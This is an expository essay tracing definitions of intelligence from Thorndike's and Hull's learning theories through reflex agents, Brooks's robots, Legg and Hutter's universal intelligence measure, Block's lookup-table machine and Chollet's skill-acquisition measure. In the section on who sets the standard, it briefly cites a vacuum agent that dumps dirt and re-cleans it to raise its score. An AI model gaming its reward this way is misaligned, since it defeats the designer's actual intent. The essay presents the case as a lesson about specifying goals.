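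Thorndike's interest in responses began with animals. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), earlier researchers had given learners a fixed lesson, such as a poem or the Morse code. Thorndike instead put chicks, cats and dogs in situations where they could respond in several ways and the first response would probably fail. A cat in a closed box might claw, bite and push until it happened to work the latch. Over many trials, it escaped sooner. Thorndike explained this with his *law of effect*, which states that a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that came before the result.

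In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1927) extended this idea to reasoning. They proposed that reasoning uses the same connections as the association of ideas, only many more of them. Most psychologists of the time thought that abstraction and reasoning depended on a quite different process from association. In their view, people of higher and lower intellect who have had the same upbringing differ in how many connections they can form.

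A connection from *a* to *b* exists if *b* follows *a* within about a second unless something prevents it. In a child who knows the multiplication table, for example, "2 times 5" leads to "10". The second item can be an idea or a movement, or the suppression of either, and two ideas can together produce a result that neither produces alone.

To show how people might differ, Thorndike and colleagues imagined two people with the same four ideas. In the first person, each idea leads straight to the same movement. In the second, ideas lead mostly to other ideas, singly and in combination. The second person's connections are more numerous and arranged differently. The arrangement may matter more than the number, because even a thousand connections that all led straight from an idea to a movement would not allow a train of thought.

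A computer's logic circuits also need connections that can trigger, block and combine. A large enough network of such connections could run the evaluation loop, with some ideas representing possible actions and others representing their results. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with an evaluation definition.

J. W. Tilton tested the hypothesis on 250 boys who were finishing eighth grade. He measured reasoning with sentence completion, arithmetic problems and analogies, and association with vocabulary, routine arithmetic and general information. If reasoning depended on a separate mechanism, the reasoning scores should correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with the association scores. Thorndike and his colleagues considered the evidence for their hypothesis fairly substantial. However, even a very high correlation between the two groups of tests would not rule out separate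 mechanisms, because the two could vary together if, for instance, both depended on the quality of a boy's schooling.

### Hull's attempt to derive purpose from habit

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, tried to show that simple connections would produce foresight and purpose. Gondra (2009) traces some of Hull's mechanisms to 1925 and 1926, when Hull was analysing Köhler's experiments with apes.

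Hull's 1930 paper *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* starts with an animal that reacts to a regular sequence of events. Suppose a tap squeaks, a hose stiffens and water hits a dog. The dog pricks up its ears, turns its head and runs. Each reaction also causes a sensation inside the dog. Because that sensation is present when the next event occurs, it becomes able to trigger the next reaction by itself. After enough repetitions, the squeak alone starts the whole chain of reactions. If the chain runs faster than the events, the dog leaves before the water arrives. Hull called this foresight, because the dog reacts to something that has not happened yet.

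The middle reactions in such a chain may do nothing except set off the next one. Hull called them *pure stimulus acts* and suggested observing them by asking people which finger they put through the buttonhole when they button a coat with one hand. Most can't say until their hand has crept towards the coat and gone through the motions. Such movements can become very small. Thorndike had released some cats from a box only when they licked themselves, and the lick eventually shrank to a turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue. Hull thought that pure stimulus acts were a rudimentary kind of thought.

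Hull also had to explain how animals drop unnecessary steps, since repetition should strengthen every step in the chain. He proposed that hunger, or any other stimulus that lasts throughout the sequence, becomes connected to every response in it. In his example, the second response in a chain of five gets a total of 4 units of strength, 2 from the sensation of the first response and 2 from hunger. The fifth response gets 5 from hunger alone, so the animal jumps from the first response to the last. Similarly, someone who has worked out 49 × 67 on paper may later answer 3,283 at once. But the jump depends on the strengths Hull chose. He expected hunger to be most strongly connected to the final response, and said that experiments would have to confirm this.

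In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) turned these ideas into a system of definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. Hull calls a response "correct" if it leads to reinforcement, an event such as eating that strengthens the connections active around that time. An incorrect response is not reinforced and weakens.

Suppose a hungry animal has a wrong response with strength 10 and a right one with strength 7, and always makes the stronger one. If each failure takes 2 from the wrong response, the animal makes two errors and then switches to the right response, which food strengthens. It finds the right response without being able to identify it beforehand. Hull also assumed that failure weakens other responses to some extent. If each failure also takes 1 from the right response, and a response needs a strength of at least 5 to occur, both responses will be at 4 after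 three errors. The animal then gives up without having tried the right response. Hull thought this kind of prediction especially important because nobody had yet tested it.

Hull used fragments of the response to a goal to explain how behaviour can be directed at that goal. A rat that eats at the end of a maze chews and salivates. Slight versions of these movements begin to occur earlier, and they cause a sensation that lasts through the maze and becomes connected to the turns that lead to food. Hull called such a fragment a *fractional anticipatory goal reaction*. UTEP's *Clark Hull* describes it as a way to explain, in terms of stimuli and responses, how a rat learns that turning right in a maze leads to a reward. Hull also used it to explain disappointment, as when monkeys that had solved a problem expecting one food tended to refuse another that they would normally have eaten.

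Hull defined striving as behaviour that varies when blocked, while the same anticipatory reaction keeps directing it to the same end. This is close to James's idea of a fixed end reached by variable means, and it puts something like a goal inside the animal, which defining intelligence as responses to stimuli does not require. But the animal does not use the anticipatory reaction to predict where each possible response would lead, and it makes whichever response is strongest.

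Those strengths can still carry information about distance. In Hull's system, connections closer to reinforcement grow stronger. A rat that follows its strongest responses may therefore take a short route, for much the same reason that an agent can follow stored numbers across the grid. The difference appears when somebody blocks the route, because the old strengths remain until failures weaken them, even if the rat has seen the new barrier.

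Hull claimed less for his system than his critics sometimes suggested. He wrote that none of his theorems extended to rational, morally responsible human behaviour, and he offered them as a first step. Timms (2018) writes in *In praise of dead behaviourists* that Hull's school effectively ended when his follower Kenneth Spence died in 1967.

### Thurstone's unfinished acts

In *The Nature of Intelligence* (1924), L. L. Thurstone rejected the starting point of these theories. He argued that conduct begins in the organism and that a stimulus only modifies what the organism was already going to do. For example, a hungry person goes looking for food, and the sight of a café affects where the search ends.

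In Thurstone's account, an impulse starts vague and becomes more definite until it turns into a movement. "Eat something" becomes "eat out", then "go to the café on the corner", and finally a particular set of steps. Intelligence is the capacity to become conscious of an impulse at an early stage, hold it back, and choose among alternatives that are still vague. An organism without this capacity acts on every impulse and finds out what works through actual contact with things.

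Thurstone distinguished higher levels by how incomplete an act can be when the organism tests it:

- An animal can use what it senses as a sign of what contact would bring, but its choices concern only its present surroundings.
- A child can also imagine actions involving things that are absent.
- An adult can consider a type of action without imagining any bodily movements.

Choosing early can rule out many actions with one decision. Suppose our hungry person can choose from five kinds of restaurant, with ten of each. Comparing them all takes 50 evaluations, while choosing a kind first and then a restaurant takes 15. The person might miss an excellent restaurant of a kind that usually disappoints, but rejecting a bad plan when it is still only "eat out" saves a trip to the restaurant.

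Hull's pure stimulus acts are also unfinished acts, but he mainly explained how a learned chain runs ahead of events. Thurstone needed something that could stop the chain and take another course. He described this as inhibition and trial-and-error choice but did not specify a mechanism. Like his 1921 account, this comes close to evaluation, and it also identifies the organism's wants as the source of the standard used in the choice.

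### Reflex agents and the types above them

In AI, a designer can build the connections between stimuli and responses directly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* starts with a *simple reflex agent*, which chooses its action from its current input alone. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise it moves to the other square.

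Suppose both squares are dirty at the start, each clean square earns a point per step, and clean squares stay clean. The agent cleans its first square, moves, and cleans the second, which is the fastest way to clean both. Over 1,000 steps it scores 1,998 points. It keeps moving back and forth between the clean squares, which doesn't lower its score. But if each move lost a point, it would score 1,000, while an agent that stopped moving after cleaning both squares would score 1,997. To know when to stop, that agent needs to remember that the square it left is clean, which a simple reflex agent can't do.

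If the cleaner cannot sense which square it is in, it is even worse off. Any fixed response to a clean square will leave it pushing against the outer wall forever if it starts in the wrong place. Flipping a coin to choose left or right solves this and gets it to the other square in two steps on average.

Russell and Norvig describe three further types of agent, using a self-driving taxi as an example:

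| Type | What it uses to choose an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex agent | The current input and a set of rules | Brakes when it sees brake lights ahead |
| Model-based reflex agent | Rules and a record of what it cannot currently sense | Uses the previous camera frame to tell whether the lights have just come on |
| Goal-based agent | Predictions and a goal | Turns left because that leads to the passenger's destination |
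| Utility-based agent | Predictions and a score for each outcome | Chooses between a quick route and a safer one |

The third type, the goal-based agent, is the first to evaluate progress toward a goal. The second type uses its world model only to work out the current state of the world, then follows a rule to choose its action. A new destination is enough to change a goal-based taxi's behaviour, whereas someone would have to replace the reflex taxi's rules about where to turn.

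Russell and Norvig define a *rational* agent as one that chooses the action with the best expected performance, given what it has sensed and already knows. The simple vacuum cleaner is rational under the first scoring rule, although they point out that it "has no idea what its utility function is". But they call simple reflex agents limited in intelligence, because a rule based on the current input works only if that input contains everything needed for the decision.

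### Braitenberg's vehicles

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines even simpler than the vacuum cleaner. One has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each of two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives the wheel connected to it.

Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left makes a vehicle's left sensor read 5 and its right sensor read 3. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left and speeds towards the lamp. Braitenberg described the first vehicle as a coward and the second as aggressive. When he made light slow the wheels instead of speeding them up, one wiring arrangement produced a vehicle that approached a lamp and stopped facing it, as if it loved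 the lamp.

Braitenberg warned that it is much easier to invent such a machine than to work out its mechanism by watching it. An observer who saw only the vehicle charging at the lamp might suppose that it had a goal, a way to measure distance and perhaps hostility toward the lamp. The vehicle, whose sensors are wired to the motors on the opposite sides, corrects its heading as it moves, so it satisfies a feedback definition if we take facing the lamp as the goal. But nothing in the wiring marks that heading as a target, and swapping two wires would make the vehicle turn away from the lamp.

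### A Brooks robot from sensor to motor

The roboticist Rodney Brooks combined several reactions of this kind in one machine. His MIT memo *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) describes a control system built in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer makes the robot avoid objects, the next makes it wander and the third makes it explore. The usual design instead sends information through a series of stages, including perception, modelling and planning, before the robot moves.

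His early robot Allen had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. In its lowest layer, one module turned the echoes into distances. Another treated each object as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance. For example, if a wall 1 metre to the left pushed with a force of 1 unit, a chair 2 metres to the right would push back with ¼, leaving a total of ¾ to the right. If the total force was large enough, the layer turned the robot in the direction of that force and drove it forward. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then hurry away.

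The second layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, adjusted it for the pushes from nearby objects, and sent the result in place of the lowest layer's command. The third layer looked for a distant place and replaced the random heading with one that led there. Artificial Human Companions says that such a robot seems to explore its surroundings very intelligently, although it has no map or three-dimensional model. However, the third layer did hold a target while the robot travelled and checked its progress from the turning of the wheels, so it worked by feedback.

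Brooks later summed up his case against internal models as "The world is its own best model," a line quoted in A History of AI. A stored map goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, and updating it takes time the robot could spend reacting. If the robot instead checks its sensors whenever it needs a fact, it has no map to update. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* says this movement's robots replace the cycle of sensing, thinking and acting with one of sensing and acting, and reports that they have managed a navigation task.

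The argument works well for facts that a robot can sense easily when it needs them. In Albus's terms, a robot can look at the world to answer "What is?" questions but not "What if?" questions. A reflex that stops the robot at any edge would keep it from falling down the stairs, if its designer had anticipated them.

### Kirsh's objection

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which Jordanous (2020) revisits, Brooks proposed building his robots without explicit representations and developing their intelligence in the order in which intelligence had evolved. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He agreed that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning, especially if an animal's senses pick out just what matters for the task. But he argued that some activities depend on information the senses can't currently supply,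 such as taking precautions against a future danger, predicting what someone else will do, and working out how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel. A reflex can respond to something absent, such as a future winter, only if something present stands in for it.

Responding to a present cue is sometimes enough to prepare for the future. A squirrel that buries nuts when the days shorten prepares for winter without representing it. This works because winter has followed short days throughout the evolution of squirrels. Someone who stores food because of a strike planned for next month has no such cue.

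Brooks argued partly from the history of life. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense well, and a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert reasoning. He inferred that language and expert reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can act and react. This is a weak answer to Kirsh, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to difficulty, and even if these abilities were easy to add, they would still be additions to the ability to act and react.

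Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory, is a better answer. Toto followed walls and recorded landmarks, each in a small module linked to its neighbours. When someone selected a landmark as the destination, its module sent a signal from neighbour to neighbour, which the robot used to find a short way there. It could therefore return to places it could no longer sense. The signal spread backwards from the goal, much as we numbered the squares of the grid.

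Toto supports part of each position. Brooks was right that a robot can find its way without a central map or a separate planner, since Toto's record of places consisted of many small behaviours. But Toto still needed a record of places it could not currently sense, as Kirsh would expect, and by following the signal it used something very like path distance.

### Who decides what counts as good?

Calling a response good requires a standard, but defining intelligence by responses does not require the system itself to have that standard. In his puzzle-box experiments with cats, Thorndike set the standard himself. Licking was the right response for some cats only because he had decided to open the door when they licked, and scratching was the right response for others.

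People who write intelligence tests also supply a standard for judging responses. Thorndike and colleagues gave the example of a test that asked high-school graduates to fill two gaps in a line from Shakespeare: "God made … and … let him pass for a man." The answers included "him" and "therefore", "Adam" and "Eve", and "heaven" and "earth", and somebody had to decide how good each pair was. Thorndike and colleagues argued that arithmetic tests rest on such judgements too, but there we decide once that right answers are better than wrong ones and never revisit the decision. They considered using truth as the sole standard, with the power to predict as its test, but thought this too narrow because people also call statesmen such as Pericles and Washington intelligent.

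For a machine, the designer usually chooses the standard and may choose badly. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a designer who scores a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up. A rational agent could then clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Scoring how clean the floor is avoids this.

Hull called a response correct if it leads to reinforcement, in an attempt to base the standard on the animal itself. But what reinforces an animal depends largely on what helped its ancestors, so the standard partly comes from evolution. Hull's definition also counts some harmful responses as correct, such as a rat pressing a lever for a harmful drug.

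Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a proposal on an online forum, defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of right action. Its main argument is that goals are hard to specify, that mistakes in them may be dangerous, and that people don't have fixed goals. A common-law court can work without a final goal by following precedent. For living things, the examples come from their ancestors' history, since lineages that acted wrongly died out.

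ACI makes this precise with a formula. Let A be a record of right actions and B a possible continuation. Then

P(B is right | A, B) = M(B follows A)

where M is the probability that *Solomonoff induction* assigns. This method of prediction considers every computer program that could have produced the record and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, so ACI describes an ideal that real systems could only approximate.

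It is hard to say what counts as the same thing. Suppose the examples show an agent on the grid going up and over the wall. The rules "always go up at this wall" and "take a shortest route to (4,3)" both fit these examples. If someone blocks the top, an agent following the first rule gets stuck, while one following the second goes round the bottom. Solomonoff induction favours whichever rule has the shorter program, which may be the wrong one. Someone also has to select the examples, and a record of what survivors did includes useless or merely lucky actions.

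ACI still involves some evaluation. It describes an intelligent agent as a combination of reflexes and goal-directed subsystems, which handle predictions about the more distant future. In this account, the probability of being right also plays a role similar to that of a utility function, but it ranks whole courses of action by their fit with precedent rather than states by their distance from a goal.

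### What response definitions include and exclude

Response definitions count reflexes, instincts and practised skills as intelligent as long as the responses are good. A pianist's playing still counts when she no longer thinks about her fingers, and so does Allen's retreat from an approaching visitor. These definitions also include systems that evaluate, since a well-chosen move is a good response. If "good" means reaching (4,3), the straight-line agent behind the wall does not qualify, however carefully it compares its options.

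How much else these definitions count as intelligent depends on the range of situations they cover. A pocket calculator gives true answers to sums far more reliably than most people do, so it meets Thorndike's standard of truth within arithmetic. It would fail his tests as a whole, because he wanted a fair sample of many kinds of material and mental operation. A digger wasp responds well until someone interferes with her prey, so a definition must specify which situations count before it can be used to decide whether she is intelligent. Even then, a long enough list of prepared responses could meet any requirement that covers a finite number of situations.

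Under these definitions, a system also counts as equally intelligent whether it worked out its own responses or received them from a designer or its ancestors. Thorndike and his colleagues saw a version of this problem in people. They observed that an ordinary person in the 1920s had better ideas about lightning than Aristotle because of what others had since discovered. They therefore distinguished a person's original capacity from the quality of their responses, and accepted responses as a measure of capacity only among people with roughly equal training.

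If a good response is defined as one that achieves a goal, a response definition becomes a performance definition. Thorndike's definition remains distinct because it refers to truth. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an untreatable disease has responded well from the point of view of fact, even though the patient dies.

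## Judging by performance, and the complete table of responses

Once a good response means one that achieves a goal, it is natural to score agents directly by what they achieve. Legg and Hutter do this in *Universal Intelligence*, where they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) V(π, μ)

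Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and C is the length of the environment's shortest description. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

### The measure term by term

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, given all the observations, rewards and actions so far. Legg and Hutter don't specify how the agent arrives at these probabilities, and they allow the agent to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

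Similarly, the environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward. It also contains the goal, because the agent always tries to collect reward and whoever writes the environment decides what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

V(π, μ) needs no discount factor because the total reward from any environment is at most 1. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After a climb it always slides down, which earns 16 times as much as resting would at that step. All rewards halve with each step. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, and one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

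C(μ) is the number of bits in the shortest program that simulates the environment on some standard computer. Computer scientists call this *Kolmogorov complexity*, and Legg and Hutter write it as K. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random string of that length usually needs a program about as long as the string itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

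The weights are meant to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Suppose someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will say yes again. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, a dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still want the intelligent player to score higher on average. The formula does this because a game in which yes always pays has a shorter description than one with an exception in round 13, and so gets more weight.

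Some of the resulting rankings are surprising. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add no more than 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple agent that records how much reward has followed each action after each observation and usually repeats the action with the best record. That agent learns much as Thorndike's cats did and considers only the next reward, but it ranks higher because its method helps a little in a great many environments.

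The ranking can change with the choice of standard computer. Switching computers lengthens the shortest program that describes an environment by at most the length of a program that translates between the two computers. But a 20-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. On a computer with chess built in, Deep Blue would do very well. Legg and Hutter expect little change between simple computers, at least for highly intelligent agents, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

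Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls Υ a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, considers every environment that might have produced its history and every future that might follow, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable, but the formula does not require an agent to do any of this. V depends on the agent only through the probabilities of its actions, so two agents that give the same probabilities after every history have the same Υ, whatever happens inside them.

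### When nobody knows the goal

Υ gives too low a score to an agent that pursues something other than the reward. If the reward is for making staples, a machine that skilfully turns everything it can reach into paperclips will score badly, but it would be odd to call it stupid for that reason.

One proposal from an online forum is to score agents instead by how well they achieve intermediate goals, such as gaining energy and other resources, that help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both gather energy, so an observer could compare them without knowing the final goal of either.

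Some goals still give odd results. An agent that wanted to destroy itself as soon as possible would score badly however cleverly it pursued that goal, and so would a very impatient agent, because it would not stop to gather resources. One commenter objected that intermediate goals matter only in games with several turns, whereas an agent can also be intelligent in a one-turn game. The observer chooses the measure here, as did the biologist who counted a plant's seeds.

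### Writing a planner into a table

Suppose a planner uses path distance to find its way on the 5×5 grid with the three-square wall, and someone records its move from each free square to every other free square as the goal. The grid has 22 free squares, so the table has 22 × 21 = 462 entries, such as "at (2,3), goal (4,3): up". An agent that looks up its position and goal in this table makes the same moves as the planner without predicting or comparing anything.

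The table works for only one layout, and if somebody moves the wall, the agent may walk into it. A larger table solves this by having separate entries for each layout. There are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to choose a starting square and a different goal. Each of the other 23 squares can be free or part of a wall, so the table needs 600 × 2^23 entries, or about 5.03 billion. Where no route exists, the entry can be "stay". At three bits per action, the table takes up about 1.9 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. Nobody could distinguish it from the planner by rearranging the walls on a 5×5 grid.

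On a 10×10 grid, the same kind of table would need about 3 × 10^33 entries, several hundred thousand times the number of atoms in a human body. The planner would need no new instructions and would assign numbers to at most 100 squares to solve a problem.

The same construction works for any policy. If an agent can receive only finitely many different inputs at each step, there are only finitely many histories of any given length, and a table can list an action, or a set of probabilities, for each of them. A finite table covers only a limited number of steps. But the total reward is limited, so the reward still to come shrinks towards zero, and a long enough table can get arbitrarily close to the planner's Υ.

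Legg and Hutter accept this. They disagree with the researcher R. R. Gudwin, who wants to examine a system's architecture before judging its intelligence. Their position is "simply to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside".

### Block's machine

John McCarthy remarked briefly in 1956 that a table of answers could pass for a thinking machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used the idea to argue that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence.

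Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But judges can be gullible. A short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" was so convincing that its programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and offers a response definition, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

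Block then describes a machine that satisfies it. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps in the way Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the conversations they keep. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that start with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

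Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is a brilliant player.

The argument also applies to seeing and moving. A being could be intelligent even if its eyes sent its brain only a grid of black and white dots, and such eyes can deliver only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time. The programmers could therefore, in principle, store a suitable movement for each sequence and put the list in a robot.

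Block does not think intelligence requires a mind that works like ours. If Martians behaved as we do but processed information differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism does not count as intelligent. He can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. An evaluation definition gives a more specific reason to exclude the machine, which is that it never compares possible replies. But Block's example does not show that this is why the machine isn't intelligent. Another machine could differ from his by learning, or by applying a general rule, without predicting the effects of its replies.

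### Two replies to Block

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, there would be 10^90 possible sequences of remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Anyone who has an hour's sensible conversation with a machine can therefore be confident that it isn't using a complete table.

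This makes performance better evidence of intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence consists of performance. The table for every 5×5 grid is physically possible, and it performs as well as the planner. Legg and Hutter say that a gigantic table with a very high Υ would have an amazing ability to solve problems and that its inefficiency would not matter, so they don't rely on such a table being impossible. They also mention David Dowe's proposal to strengthen the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject. This requirement would exclude the table, but an examiner would have to look inside the machine to apply it.

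The other reply is that the intelligence belongs to whoever built the table. Block says this, but a defender of performance definitions can use it too, because high performance would still be evidence of intelligence somewhere. Block also answers the objection that this would credit every machine's intelligence to its designer. He says a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs although their parents produced them. His table is different because the programmers thought of each answer.

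This reply fits the grid example well. One pass backwards from a goal gives the right move from every starting square, so filling the table for every layout takes 25 × 2^24 passes, or about 419 million. All the comparing happened before the agent made its first move. As with the pianist's fingering, whether this counts depends on whether the agent itself has to do the comparing.

A good table does not need an intelligent builder. Somebody could fill in the 462 entries by rolling dice and, with extreme luck, get them all right, and Υ would be the same. Instincts are a more realistic example, since natural selection produced them without predicting anything.

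### Schoppers and Ginsberg on precomputed reactions

Whether anyone could build such tables became a practical question in robotics in the 1980s. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed having a planner prepare reactions to every situation in advance. An ordinary plan is a sequence of actions, and interference can ruin it. With a *universal plan*, the robot looks up its situation after every step and takes the action listed for it, so it can carry on even after interference, such as a baby knocking over the blocks in Schoppers's example. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) adds that such plans are closely related to process control programs.

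*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) carried an attack on the idea, two replies and the attacker's response. In the attack, *Universal Planning*, Matthew Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that a robot can carry out immediately, and argued that most such functions are too big to store.

Suppose a robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and a actuators, which are parts such as motors that it can also switch on or off. There are 2^n situations and therefore (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. If the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g logic gates with two inputs each, there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. Most plans need a circuit large enough for the second number to reach the first. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates is on the order of 2^n. His formulas give a somewhat smaller number, on the order of 2^n divided by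 n, but it still grows hopelessly fast. With a single actuator, the two numbers become equal at these sizes:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 10^16 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^27 |

The count applies to typical plans, and a useful plan may be far from typical. For example, the rule "act if an odd number of sensors are on" changes its answer whenever any sensor changes, but it needs only n − 1 gates. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), Schoppers's defence relied largely on the observation that planning problems are structured.

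Ginsberg doubted that interesting problems have enough structure. To stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a robot has to deal with more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, perhaps depending on whose baby it is.

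David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a reactive system that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. He called it Blockhead, which is also a nickname for Block's machine. Ginsberg had already dismissed another solution in his attack because its designer, Nils Nilsson, gave the robot special sensors for how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. A person who designs such sensors has done the hard part in advance, as with the count of unfinished blocks in the Sussman anomaly.

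Ginsberg noticed that his count also seemed to be a problem for planners, because a computer running a planner is a collection of gates. He answered that people can evidently figure out what to do, so machines should be able to copy them. But this answer weakens his argument, because if a small machine can quickly work out the right action in any situation, an engineer could lay out its successive steps as one fairly small circuit. That circuit would be a complete universal plan by Ginsberg's definition, although it would work like a planner rather than a table.

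The count therefore rules out only plans that list situations one by one. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* points out that complete universal plans become trivial if one relaxes the limit on either time or space. A robot with unlimited space can store every answer, and one with unlimited time can work out each answer when needed.

Ginsberg was happy for robots to use approximate tables for walking or playing video games, but he objected to them for tasks that need thought. He suggested that thinking could be defined as the ability to do better by putting in more mental effort. An extra minute helps a planner that has not finished searching but does not improve a table's answers. Υ cannot measure this difference because the environment waits for the agent's reply however long it takes.

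### Taking resources into account

Block's machine seems unintelligent partly because it is wasteful, so one way to repair a performance definition is to take resources into account. Stuart Russell did this by judging a program relative to the machine that runs it. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program the machine could run would achieve more, on average, in the environments it faces. The designer supplies the goal as a performance measure. Time spent thinking counts against a program if the situation gets worse in the meantime.

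For 5×5 grids, bounded optimality sometimes favours the table. A machine with two gigabytes of storage and almost no time between moves should use it, while a machine with a few kilobytes and plenty of time should plan. No machine could hold the table for 10×10 grids, so the best program has to choose its moves another way. Bounded optimality is a sensible standard for engineers, but it excludes the table only when the machine can't store it. It also gives no way to compare optimal programs on different machines, so it can't rank a planner above a thermostat whose two thresholds may well be the best program its hardware can run.

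MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows comparisons between machines. It calls an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences *optimisation power* and suggests defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. The preferences are the agent's own. On 5×5 grids the planner and the table have equal optimisation power, so everything depends on which resources we count:

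- If we count storage, and the planner takes up 2 kilobytes, the planner is almost a million times more intelligent.
- If we count time per move, the table is more intelligent, because looking up an entry is quicker than numbering twenty or so squares.
- If we count the work of filling the table, it costs as much as 419 million runs of the planner, so it pays off only for an agent with more problems than that to solve.

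Dividing by resources also favours small systems. An agent that achieves half as much with a hundredth of the resources counts as fifty times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider resource limits in a definition superfluous if reality imposes them anyway, and wrong otherwise. MIRI calls its own definition imprecise and offers it as a working tool. It is reasonable to value efficiency in a machine we have to pay for, but neither repair takes into account whether the agent compares anything.

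### Taking learning into account

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different repair in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The people who set the tasks supply the goals. In simplified form, each task contributes

difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

The numerator is larger when the test cases differ more from what the system practised on. *Priors* are what the system knew about the task at the start, and *experience* is the practice it needed to learn the rest. Practice alone can produce a great deal of skill, so Chollet looks at how little practice a system needs.

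The table for every 5×5 grid does badly by Chollet's definition because it learns nothing. But a table can imitate learning. Suppose an agent can't see the wall and can find it only by bumping into it. A table with an entry for every history of moves and bumps could send the agent along better routes after each collision, and an observer would see it improve. Chollet's examiner would have to inspect the table, or know how it was made, to find out that the better routes were stored in it from the start. His definition therefore depends on more than performance, since two agents with the same behaviour can get different scores.

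Chollet's measure still does not separate planners from tables. He measures priors by how much of a task's solution the system already contains. A planner whose designer supplied a complete method for finding routes contains the whole solution before it starts, as the table does, and neither has learned anything. By contrast, an animal in Hull's theory can acquire a new response without predicting the result of any action, and it would score well if it needed few trials.

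### Must a general agent contain a world model?

A sufficiently general agent's performance may nevertheless reveal something about what it contains. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They presented this as an answer to Brooks's case against internal models.

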